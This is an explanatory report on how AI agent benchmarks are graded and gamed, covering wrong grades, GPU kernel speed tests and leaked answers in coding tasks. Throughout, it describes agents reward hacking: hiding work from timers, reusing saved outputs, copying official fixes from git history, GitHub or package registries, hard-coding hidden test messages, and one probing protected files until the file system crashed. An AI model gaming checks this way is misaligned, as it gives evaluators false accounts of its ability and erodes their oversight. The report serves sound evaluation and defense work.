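| OSWorld-Verified | final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | answers, addresses, page content | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | the same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | answers from the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

In all, 23 of the 150 grades were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%), and five more were unclear. The type of fault depended on the type of environment. In WebArena, which controls its websites, all the wrong grades came from graders that rejected good answers. On AssistantBench, problems with the live web broke the tasks, for example when one search engine returned an error and the next required a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task is to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

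The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them by grading accuracy. On WebArena, 5 of 23 grades were wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 10 to 42%. On WorkArena, none of the 24 grades were wrong, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. WorkArena's result makes sense, though, since its graders compare specific database fields and rarely have to interpret free text.

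If 15% of failing grades are wrong, an agent's score is too low by 15% of its failure rate, not by 15 points. If 17.5% of failures on OSWorld are wrong, as in the sample, an agent that scores 86% should gain about 2.5 points, and one that scores 40% should gain over 10. Wrong passes could also make scores too high, but Dong and colleagues checked only failures.

### Two scores for the same work

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read receipts, look through email and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives during the work, and ask the user about a contradiction in the records. A language model plays the user, with only the information the task designers gave it.

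XLANG Lab hosts 31 imitation websites itself, including a bank and a team chat, to keep the environment stable. The designers kept names, dates and amounts consistent across the sites, since a mistake in one record could make the task unsolvable.

The grader compares the final state with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so agents can complete a task in different ways. Most checks inspect files or application data. For the rest, language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits the occasion, and their answers account for 11.5% of the total score. Before release, a coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task, and several AI agents tried it. This testing revealed both wrong results that passed and correct results that failed. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only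 the places along the way, a driving route also passes.

The benchmark reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses it to test agents that learn from exploring, gives the formulas. Each of the *N* tasks gets a score *s* between 0 and 1:

partial score = 100 × (sum of all *s*) / *N*

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 got a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the others must have averaged

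(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

The agent therefore did a fair amount of the work on tasks it didn't finish. But a high partial score is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score is 95%, but it completes the task only about 25% of the time (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that gets 90% on every task has a partial score of 90% and completes nothing, while one that finishes a fifth of the tasks and does nothing on the rest scores 20% on both measures.

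Full completion is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a whole task, since an expense claim with one missing document may be returned. It is also more sensitive to grading faults. In a task with 27 checkpoints, wrongly failing one would make a completed task count as a failure but lower its partial score by only about 4 points. Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results and records the partial score separately.

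Two scores of the same type may still come from different tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on all 108 tasks in the June release, but its agent can run shell commands as well as click, while most official results use only clicking and typing. The same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, also simulates the user and answers the grader's yes-or-no questions, so it partly grades its own work. *RSIAgent* uses the August release and only the 82 tasks that work offline. One of those tasks never received a valid grade because its setup failed. The evaluation counts it as zero, which can lower either score by up to 1.2 points.

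## How are compilation and speed tasks graded?

Some tasks ask an agent to make a program faster, so the grader must measure running time as well as check the result. Most of these tasks involve GPU kernels, which are small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) and are unrelated to the operating-system kernel. Running time is harder to grade than a test result because it varies from run to run and because the agent's code runs while the grader is timing it.

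KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in 2025, set the usual format. In each of its 250 main tasks, the model receives an operation written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, and must write a faster GPU version, or kernel. The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of kernels that are correct and run more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch's standard version. A correct kernel that is 1.5 times as fast counts toward fast_1 but not fast_2.

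Two chip makers have since built stricter versions. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 problems for Nvidia's B200 GPU, drawn from 124 AI models. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 operations on Huawei's Ascend, a chip designed for neural networks.

### From source code to a score

The grader first compiles the agent's code, and a kernel that doesn't compile gets no points. It then runs the kernel and a trusted reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. They rarely match exactly, because computers round after each operation and a kernel that adds numbers in a different order gets a slightly different sum. Gao and colleagues therefore calculate a relative error for each output value:

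relative error = |kernel's value − reference value| / (|reference value| + 0.0000001)

For 32-bit numbers, the average relative error must be below about 0.00012 and the largest below 0.0012. If the reference value is 2.000 and the kernel returns 2.001, the relative error is 0.0005. One such value is acceptable, but the kernel fails if most values are that far off. When the correct value is close to zero, a tiny rounding difference produces a large relative error, so the grader instead counts errors and allows up to twice as many as an ordinary processor makes at the same precision.

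Lin and colleagues then measure the kernel's speed. The first few runs are often unusually slow, so they run the kernel 10 times untimed before timing 50 runs. They do this in three trials and report the average. Before every timed run they overwrite the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Otherwise the inputs would already be in the cache, and the kernel would look faster than it is in real use. They also fix the GPU's clock speed, while Gao and colleagues run heavy calculations on the Ascend chip until its clock speed settles.

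The simplest score is the speed-up, the baseline's time divided by the kernel's time, but a slow baseline makes any kernel look good. Lin and colleagues found that some kernels three times as fast as PyTorch had closed less than 20% of the gap between PyTorch's time and the fastest time the hardware allows, while others had closed more than 80%.

Both benchmarks therefore estimate that fastest possible time. In *SOL-ExecBench*, it is the larger of two numbers: the time the chip needs for the arithmetic at full speed, and the time it needs to move the data. A B200 can move 8 terabytes per second, so a job that has to move 4 gigabytes takes at least 0.5 ms. The score for a correct kernel is then

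score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

where each term is a time. A kernel that only matches the baseline gets 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit gets 1. With a baseline of 2.0 ms and a limit of 0.5 ms, a kernel that takes 1.0 ms gets 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75.

*CANN Bench* uses the same formula for speed but also gives partial credit. Out of 100 points, compiling earns 20, correct outputs earn 30, and speed earns up to 50. A correct kernel that is no faster than the baseline gets 75 points, including 25 for speed.

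### Separate machines for compiling and timing

Compiling code needs a CPU but no GPU, so compiling and timing it on the same machine leaves an expensive GPU idle while the compiler runs. If the compiler runs while another submission is being timed, it can also slow down the CPU, which sends the GPU its work. In DSec, Huang and colleagues run FnCall in containers with and without GPUs, so a trainer can compile code in a container without a GPU and time it in one that has a GPU. Separating the two steps mainly saves money. *SOL-ExecBench* instead compiles and runs each submission in a single process.

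Timing needs a GPU that nothing else is using. FnCall offers a shared mode, in which several containers use one GPU, and an exclusive mode, in which one container has sole use of the GPU for as long as the container exists. Sharing makes better use of the hardware and is fine when the grader only checks outputs. DeepSeek uses exclusive mode for work where performance matters, such as evaluating GPU kernels.

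On a shared GPU, another job can raise or lower an agent's grade. If the other job slows the baseline from 2.0 to 3.0 ms and finishes before the agent's kernel is timed, an exact copy of the baseline will run in 2.0 ms and get credit for a 1.5-fold speed-up. If the other job instead runs while the agent's kernel is being timed, a kernel that really is faster may get no credit. Lin and colleagues avoid this by timing only one kernel at a time on each GPU.

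### How a 2.0 ms job is scored as a 20-fold gain

The main processor puts work for the GPU into a queue, called a stream, and continues without waiting for the result. To time a kernel, the grader puts one marker in the stream before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each marker. This works as long as the kernel's work is in the same stream as the markers, because otherwise the GPU can reach the second marker before the work is finished.

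Suppose the baseline takes 2.0 ms. The agent's kernel does the same work in the same time, but in a stream that the timer doesn't cover, and the two markers are only 0.1 ms apart:

recorded speed-up = 2.0 / 0.1 = 20

actual speed-up = 2.0 / 2.0 = 1

Checking the output doesn't reveal the problem, because the GPU has finished and produced a correct result by the time the grader looks. One such error can also distort a whole benchmark. In a benchmark of ten tasks where the other nine show no improvement, the average speed-up is 2.9. The geometric mean, which some benchmarks use because it is less sensitive to extreme values, is still 1.35.

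The hardware limit can expose the error. If the job has to move 4 gigabytes, it can't finish in 0.1 ms, and the formula gives an impossible score of 1.5 / (−0.4 + 1.5) ≈ 1.36. Both benchmarks flag such results for review but don't treat them as proof of cheating, since the estimated limit may be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the inputs, not their values, so a kernel that legitimately saves work on repetitive data could beat it. The limit doesn't expose smaller errors. A recorded time of 0.6 ms would be physically possible but would still give a false speed-up of 3.3.

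### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A well-known case of false speed-ups came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers tested the published kernels almost immediately and found that one kernel with a very large claimed speed-up was slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the grading code to bypass the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

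Gao and colleagues describe a similar flaw in KernelBench. A kernel that did nothing could receive memory that still contained the reference program's answer, so the grader found a correct output. Unlike the kernel in the 2.0 ms example, this one computes nothing, so both the correctness result and the speed-up are false.

### Defenses against false speed-ups

The two newer benchmarks have defenses against each of these problems:

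| Cause of the false speed-up | *SOL-ExecBench* | *CANN Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the timed interval | forbids extra streams, watches for extra threads, waits for all GPU work to finish | restricts extra streams; gives speed points only for work it can trace to the submitted kernel |
| Results saved from an earlier run | checks several random inputs; gives each timed run a new copy of the input at a new memory address | runs each operation in a new process; adds hidden cases; can repeat the check with fresh inputs |
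| Calls to an existing library | accepts kernels built on Nvidia's own libraries | forbids handing over the main work |
| Interference with the timer | checks that the timing functions are still the original ones | rejects a run if its timing tools are no longer trustworthy |
| Less precise arithmetic | tightens the permitted error | sets a permitted error for each number format |

When Lin and colleagues ran their own kernel-writing agents on the benchmark, they rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for problems like these. Of those, 259 used less precise arithmetic, 134 interfered with the timer, 100 hid work in other streams, and 67 reused saved outputs.

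The 14.5% includes some borderline cases in which the kernel uses lower precision. This is a normal way to speed up a kernel, and Lin and colleagues allow it if the outputs stay within tight limits. Without these cases, the share falls to about 8%. The count also depends partly on a language model that checks the code for suspicious patterns, and it can't include shortcuts that nobody noticed.

It is difficult to stop a kernel from reusing saved results because the grader has to run the same kernel many times. Moving the input to a new memory address prevents the kernel from matching it by location, but not by its values, which stay the same. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming projects, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) change the input slightly on every timed call. They added this after attacking an early version of their grader with a program that stored its answers. On an encryption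 function, that program got a speed-up of 194, compared with 38 for the reference solution.

Hidden cases help against a different kind of memorization, in which the kernel contains answers to the published tests. *CANN Bench* has 20 public cases for each operation and keeps 80 more hidden for its online leaderboard. But the leaderboard wasn't open when Gao and colleagues published the benchmark, so people who ran it had only the public cases. The repeated check with fresh inputs was also off by default.

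The benchmarks disagree about library calls because some measure only how fast the code runs, while others test whether an agent can write the kernel itself, which a call to Nvidia's libraries would defeat. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs each submission once, replaces the agent's kernel with one that does nothing, and runs it again. If the output stays the same, the agent's kernel wasn't needed. It also scans the code for forbidden calls and, on Nvidia hardware, looks for traces of the kernel in a log of GPU activity. Together, these checks caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five.

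The defenses can also penalize honest work. Some fast programs use several streams to do independent jobs at the same time, and *SOL-ExecBench* rejects them. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels in language models gain little from extra streams. This rule is reasonable for their benchmark but would be a poor choice for programs made up of many small jobs.

### Measuring the whole application

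A kernel can also be correct and fast in a test but useless in practice. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each kernel inside the software it was written for. Its 31 tasks come from pull requests to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. The agent writes its kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The grader puts the kernel into the full program, runs the unit tests, and then checks the accuracy and speed of a language model that uses it.

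The two speed measurements are how long the model takes to produce its first token and how long it takes for each token after that. To pass, a kernel must not reduce the model's accuracy, and both speeds must be at least 98% of what the original developers' kernel achieves. The 2% allowance covers normal variation, which averaged about 1% in repeated runs.

On average, the five models tested passed all unit tests on 43.2% of the tasks but met all the requirements on only 18.7%. More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests therefore made the language model less accurate or too slow. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, succeeded on 8 of the 31 tasks. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

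This approach makes some shortcuts pointless. If a kernel puts its work in another stream, the language model still has to wait for the result before it can produce the next token. But changes to a single kernel can be hard to see. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the application's running time, doubling its speed makes the whole application only about 2.6% faster, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the same kernel is 40% slower than the original, it adds 2% to the total time and still just passes. Whole-application tests are therefore better at showing whether a kernel is safe to use than how good it is, so an isolated test is still useful for measuring that.

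### Rebuilding from source

The same precautions apply to other compiled programs. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents work over 5 to 15 steps to write software such as a Go compiler or a database, or to speed up existing libraries. To grade a step, the grader has to run a program the agent wrote, which could search the machine for the answers or change the score.

Zeng and colleagues grade each step in a separate container, as in clean-container grading, and don't use any compiled program the agent left behind. The grader recompiles the agent's source code so that the program it tests matches the code it inspected. It runs the new program under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. It stops all of the agent's processes before calculating the reward.

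Each restriction blocks an attack that would otherwise work. When Zeng and colleagues attacked an early grader for the Go compiler, a program that read the expected outputs passed 62 of 133 cases. In another task, a background process changed the reward to a pass.

For speed tasks, the grader itself also builds the timing program and the original library. It checks that the function it times is the one the library uses, since an agent could otherwise speed up a copy that nothing calls. It uses different inputs for the correctness check and the timing, so the code can't run faster by reusing answers it saved during the check.

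A step gets a reward of zero if the code doesn't compile, if fewer tests run than expected, or if grading takes too long. This prevents an agent from passing by stopping the tests. But a slow grading machine could also cause a timeout, which would fail an agent whose code is correct.

*Multi-step SWE* grades speed tasks as all or nothing. To pass, a program must produce correct outputs and have a greater average speed-up than the reference solution, whose speed-up ranges from 1.2 to 37.6 depending on the step. Across the nine models tested, 94.3% of results on speed tasks were correct, and 88.2% of failures were correct programs that were too slow. An agent whose code is just as fast as the reference solution could pass on one run and fail on the next only because timings vary.

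## How can an environment give away the answer?

In most repository tasks, the agent has to fix a bug that someone has already fixed. The official fix may still be in the repository's history, on GitHub, in a later release of the library, or in a file the task's builders forgot to delete. These leaks have different causes and need different remedies, some of which also remove things an honest agent would use.

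### Later commits in the repository's history

Git saves each version of a project as a commit. To build a task, a developer downloads the whole repository and returns it to the base commit. This changes the working files but deletes nothing from the history. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) explains that the repository still holds everything up to the day of the download unless someone removes it. An agent that searches this history for words from the issue can find the official fix and copy it.

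Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 report of this leak in SWE-bench, issue 465 on the project's GitHub page. Naman Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the maintainers then removed later commits from the task images and did more cleaning in early 2026. The study is by Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models.

By then, other teams had copied the images or the method, and the leak kept returning. Jain's images dated from before the fix. A user reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, but it was still there in 2026, when it misled Adams and colleagues at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Laguna M.1, a model they were training, improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, because the agent was finding the fixes in the history. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger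 models, but it had made no such jump on other benchmarks.

Adams and colleagues found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and in the build scripts of SWE-PolyBench, though not in its published images. Other branches had been deleted from SWE-bench Multilingual, but its tags, which mark releases, remained, and some could lead to the solution. Poolside sent fixes to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Harbor, a program for running agent evaluations.

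Some models gain much more from this leak than others. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that it raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the models it affected. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing later commits from the repositories. The build code had already removed them from the Python repositories, but not from those in other languages. Removing the rest lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0.

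Each of these scores comes from a single run, so a drop of 2 points could be due to chance. But none of the eight models did better after the cleaning. If cleaning had no effect and each model was equally likely to gain or lose, that would happen about once in 256 times.

Git keeps commits even after the branches and tags that lead to them are deleted, so an agent that knows a later commit's identifier can still open it. The experiments in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore also purge the later commits from storage and check that none are left. If the check fails, the run doesn't start, which happened 12 times.

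A later review of 386 trajectories from those experiments found five more in which the agent had opened a commit that touched the same files as the official fix. It is debatable whether these were leaks, because the commits were older than the fix and developers also read old commits to find out when and why a bug appeared. In one case in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the task described a bug as the return of an earlier one and gave the earlier issue's number. The agent looked up how the developers had fixed it the first time, as a human developer would have done. But when a bug returns, an old commit may already contain the answer.

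*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, gives rules for telling a leak from ordinary research. A commit is a leak if it is newer than the base commit, cites the same issue and changes the same files as the reference solution. Older commits and code already in the working files don't count. Issue numbers alone are unreliable, because SWE-bench numbers its Django tasks by pull request and developers may cite a different series.

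Some harnesses remove the whole history and give the agent a repository with a single commit. The evaluation in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead forbids the usual commands for reading history and, if a harness can't block them, counts a passing run that used one as a failure. This deters lookups, but it would wrongly fail an agent that read the history only to find out why an old function exists. Deleting only the later commits seems a better default, as long as somebody checks that they are gone.

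Agents may search a repository's history for the answer even after it has been cleaned. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed later commits and blocked the network for tasks that didn't need it. The agent still searched the history in 21.1% of attempts, and 56.6% of these passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. The search no longer seemed to help, although agents may search more often on hard tasks, which could hide a benefit. In another 4.3% of attempts, the agent looked for existing solution material, and 72.3% of those passed.

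### The fix on the public web

Cleaning the history does little good if the agent can open the same commit on GitHub. During the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the passes had depended on the lookup. On the 237, the model could do the work itself or had another source, possibly its memory.

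Another revision of the same benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 roughly indicate how many results change by chance between runs, so the leaks probably account for most of the 186.

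For Cursor's study, Jain also had an AI auditor read 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro and judge whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful trajectories. In 57% of all trajectories, the agent had found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it had found the fix in the repository's history.

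Jain then repeated the evaluation in a stricter harness that replaced the history with a single commit until grading and blocked all network access except to package registries, where developers get libraries.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard to strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard to strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% to 73.0% | 91.2% to 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% to 54.0% | 79.2% to 71.6% |
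| Claude Opus 4.6 | less than 1 point lower | 76.3% to 76.1% |

The fall is much smaller than the auditor's 63% might suggest. If the audited runs are the ones behind the score of 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points

but Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points in the strict harness. About three quarters of the passes with a retrieved fix would then have survived, a little more than the two thirds in Dan and colleagues' test. Opus 4.8 apparently looked up many fixes that it didn't need.

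Cursor has a commercial interest in the results. Composer competes with the other models, and the study helps the case for benchmarks built from non-public code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, which it promotes. But Composer lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro, and on SWE-bench Multilingual it dropped from ninth among the 18 listed configurations to last.

The fall in scores is better evidence than the 63% figure, which relies on a model's judgments, for which Jain gives no error rate. A strict harness could also lower scores by blocking legitimate research, but Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that legitimate work on these tasks rarely needs the web or the old commits. Jain blocked both at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

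Jain concludes that newer models look up answers far more often than older ones, though the gaps were generally smaller for GPT models. Telling a model to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to look up answers. Dan and colleagues saw far fewer lookups with the newer Claude Opus 5. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. This doesn't prove that Opus 5 is more honest, since the harness and instructions may have differed from Cursor's, but lookups evidently don't increase with every new model.

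An evaluator has to control more than the sandbox to close this channel. Many harnesses offer a web-search tool that runs on an outside server, so its requests bypass the sandbox's network filter. Dan and colleagues turned such tools off and let the sandbox connect only to the model's address. Links in the issue text can also lead to the fix, so *Code Isn't Memory* removed links to the project's own pages from the task descriptions.

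An allowlist is safer than blocking individual sites, because a blocklist has to anticipate every place that might have a copy of the answer. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, which worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but the setup and grading programs needed GitHub to install software, and agents had good reasons to read other libraries' source code there. When agents couldn't reach GitHub, some tried web archives, another code-hosting site or package registries, though not always successfully.

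### Newer releases and copies of the benchmark

Even a short allowlist can expose the answer if it includes package registries. Packages often contain a library's source code, including the repaired function in any release after the fix. Cursor's strict harness still permitted package registries, so the 73.0% result may include some retrieved answers. At Poolside, one agent tried to download a different release of the library it was supposed to repair so it could read the relevant function.

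Huang and colleagues observed the same behavior on DeepSeek's platform, where agents installed newer releases to find code that already did what the task required. Other agents used a package service to get code hosted on GitHub, or searched the network for reachable mirrors (servers with copies of public software). Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much it raised scores.

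The simplest remedy is to put all the required packages into the image and block the registries, but correct solutions that need another library may then fail. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that couldn't download a package built a fake one outside their patch, so their work passed in their own sandbox but failed in a clean container. A registry mirror that offered only releases from before the base commit would let agents install software without exposing the fix, but someone would have to set the right date for every task.

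The image may also contain a newer release of the software the agent is asked to fix. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a program for processing data. The image contained a copy of jq from after the fix, so the bug didn't appear when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. The builder could have prevented this by installing a version from the time of the issue.

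An agent may also find a copy of the benchmark. Public benchmarks come with their reference solutions and hidden tests, and other people republish them. In Jain's study, one agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included both. Another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. Nobody can remove every copy of a published benchmark, so evaluators have to block access to the copies or use tasks whose answers they haven't published.

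Original tasks can have answers online too. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which doesn't take its tasks from public pull requests, has one that asks the agent to extract the moves of a computer game from a video. According to Adams and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.4 searched for the moves on a website for people who try to finish games as fast as possible. Blocking the whole web would make this task impossible, because the agent has to download the video from YouTube.

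### Files left over from building the task

Builders usually run the reference solution to check that a task works, which can leave the answer in temporary files or logs. If they then save the machine as an image, every agent that works on the task gets those files. DeepSeek deletes such leftovers and uses separate accounts for the agents that build a task and those that attempt it. Test files can end up in an image in the same way. Dan and colleagues repaired 40 images in their first round, some because of leaked test files.

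Agents had looked for answers in the platform's own files in the sandbox. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, one agent tried to read protected files through a little-used file system function. The attempt damaged the file system, which then shut down. Searching for answers can therefore disrupt other work as well as make a grade unreliable.

File permissions help only if they have no gaps, so keeping the answers off the machine is safer. Clean-container grading makes this possible for hidden tests.

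### Instructions that contain the solution

Sometimes the task description itself contains the solution. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the original issue described the official fix exactly, including which files to change. Such a task tests little more than whether the agent can follow directions, though it may be realistic, since people who report a bug sometimes know how to fix it.

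In SWE-Bench Pro, people wrote longer instructions for each task, and some of these instructions went through the official patch file by file or copied expected values from the tests. Dan and colleagues repaired 18 such tasks and discarded 4. One instruction, for the email program Tutanota, specified which block of error-handling code to change in which function. The new version requires only that an error in the encryption library reach the rest of the program as one of Tutanota's own error types.

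Removing too much detail causes the opposite problem, because the instruction then leaves out something the tests require. Dan and colleagues' rule was that the instruction must state every behavior the hidden tests check, but not how the official patch achieves it. A second engineer who had not seen the official patch wrote a solution from each edited instruction, and they kept the edit only if that solution passed the tests.

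Applying the rule still requires judgment. Reviewers rejected the auditors' complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of these complaints were about leaked solutions, more than about any other fault. For example, an agent has to know a function's name if the hidden tests call the function by that name, even though the name may look like a hint.

### Answers that the model remembers

A model may have read the fix during training, and no network filter can remove it from the model's memory. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested this by giving two Claude models only the text of an issue and asking which files the fix would change. Without any code or list of files, a model should often be unable to tell. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two other collections of issues from popular Python projects, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench.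 Claude 3.5 got these results:

| Files named correctly from the issue alone | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the files in the fix | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| At least one of them | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |

The first row probably exaggerates the role of memory. On SWE-bench Verified, the values in the two rows are close, which suggests that most fixes change only one file. Fixes in the other collections seem to involve more files, so naming all of them is harder. The second row is a fairer comparison, and in that row Claude 3.5 did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the others.

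That is still a large gap, but it could have causes other than memorized fixes. The issues in SWE-bench Verified may mention file names more often, or the model may know the layout of famous projects such as Django without having memorized any particular fix. When the models also received a list of the project's files, most of the advantage in naming at least one correct file disappeared. Claude 3.5 even did slightly better on the January issues from SWE-rebench, at 87.2% compared with 83.6%.

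OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.2 knew a parameter from a later release is more direct, because the knowledge appeared in the model's reasoning. Dan and colleagues accept that their network block can't stop models from remembering fixes, since the public fixes are older than the models they tested. Some of the 99% scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 may therefore include remembered answers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using issues created after a model was trained, but they need a steady supply of new ones.

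### Private code and open access

Jain argues for building benchmarks from private repositories instead. If the fix was never public, the agent can't find it on the web and is unlikely to have seen it in training, so evaluators can leave the network open and let agents use their usual tools. The main drawback is that outsiders can't inspect the tasks. OpenAI and others could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, while users of CursorBench have to trust the company that makes it, which is also ranking its own model.

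Benchmarks built from private code can also leak answers if the agent has access to the company's systems. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes this happening in a benchmark the company built from its own code. In 12 runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5, agents used GitHub's command-line program to look for the pull request that contained the answer. Superconductor now deletes everything newer than the base commit, keeps the earlier history and restricts web access.

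Developers search the web every day, so an evaluator who wants to know how useful an agent will be to them should let it search too. Jain makes this point, as do Adams and colleagues. But scores with and without open web access measure different things, so evaluators should publish the access rules along with the score.

Even with clear rules, some cases are hard to judge. On a Terminal-Bench task about rendering an image, an agent at Poolside found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem, and used it for ideas. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call this cheating, because recognizing that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important part of programming. They also added an instruction to SWE-Bench Pro tasks telling agents not to copy solutions from the web or from other parts of the repository's history. In early tests on a model especially prone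 to copying, the instruction reduced copying but didn't eliminate it.

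## How can a grader pass work that was not done?

An agent can get a false pass without finding the official fix. The tests may be weak enough to accept a wrong patch, or one that handles only the tested cases. The agent may also be able to change something the grader relies on, such as test files, settings, installed packages or the file that stores the reward. Fixing these faults requires both better tests and protection against tampering, because neither remedy fixes both.

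### Weak tests in SWE-bench

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 passing patches from an agent running GPT-4 with the developers' own fixes. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the official fix, for a total of 31% of the passes. Corrections lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests account for only 3.4 points of the drop. The rest came from issues that contained the solution and from 35 passes that were not confirmed in the test logs.

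These judgments came from reading the code, which can lead to mistakes. For example, Aleithan and colleagues call a Django patch for reversing an ordered set incorrect because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the official fix reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches may well do the same thing.

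In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran agents' patches against extra tests that GPT-4o wrote for each task. Two of the researchers examined every case where the official fix and an agent's patch got different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. In one task, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data. The original test removes the *x* and *y* values from the same rows, so it passed a patch that raises an error when only an *x* value is missing.

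The program that reads the test log caused almost as many false passes. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the name of a test and miss the real one. After Yu and colleagues fixed it, another 79 passes proved false. All the corrections together changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard, though the top agent's score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

### Attacking the tests on purpose

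Both studies looked at patches from agents that were trying to solve the issue. Such patches can leave major weaknesses in the tests undetected. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) therefore told a language model to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan calls a patch an *exploit* if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution, and calls a task *hackable* if it accepts at least one exploit.

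The attacking model gets the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it must not copy. It proposes up to three patches, and the standard grader runs them in the task's image. Rajan then checks every passing patch in two steps:

1. A program compares its changed lines with those of the reference solution, ignoring spaces and comments. If they match, the patch is the official fix and doesn't count.
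2. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones that the issue describes. The script runs twice on the reference solution, so that Rajan can discard inputs with unstable results, and once on the patch. The patch is an exploit if any remaining result differs.

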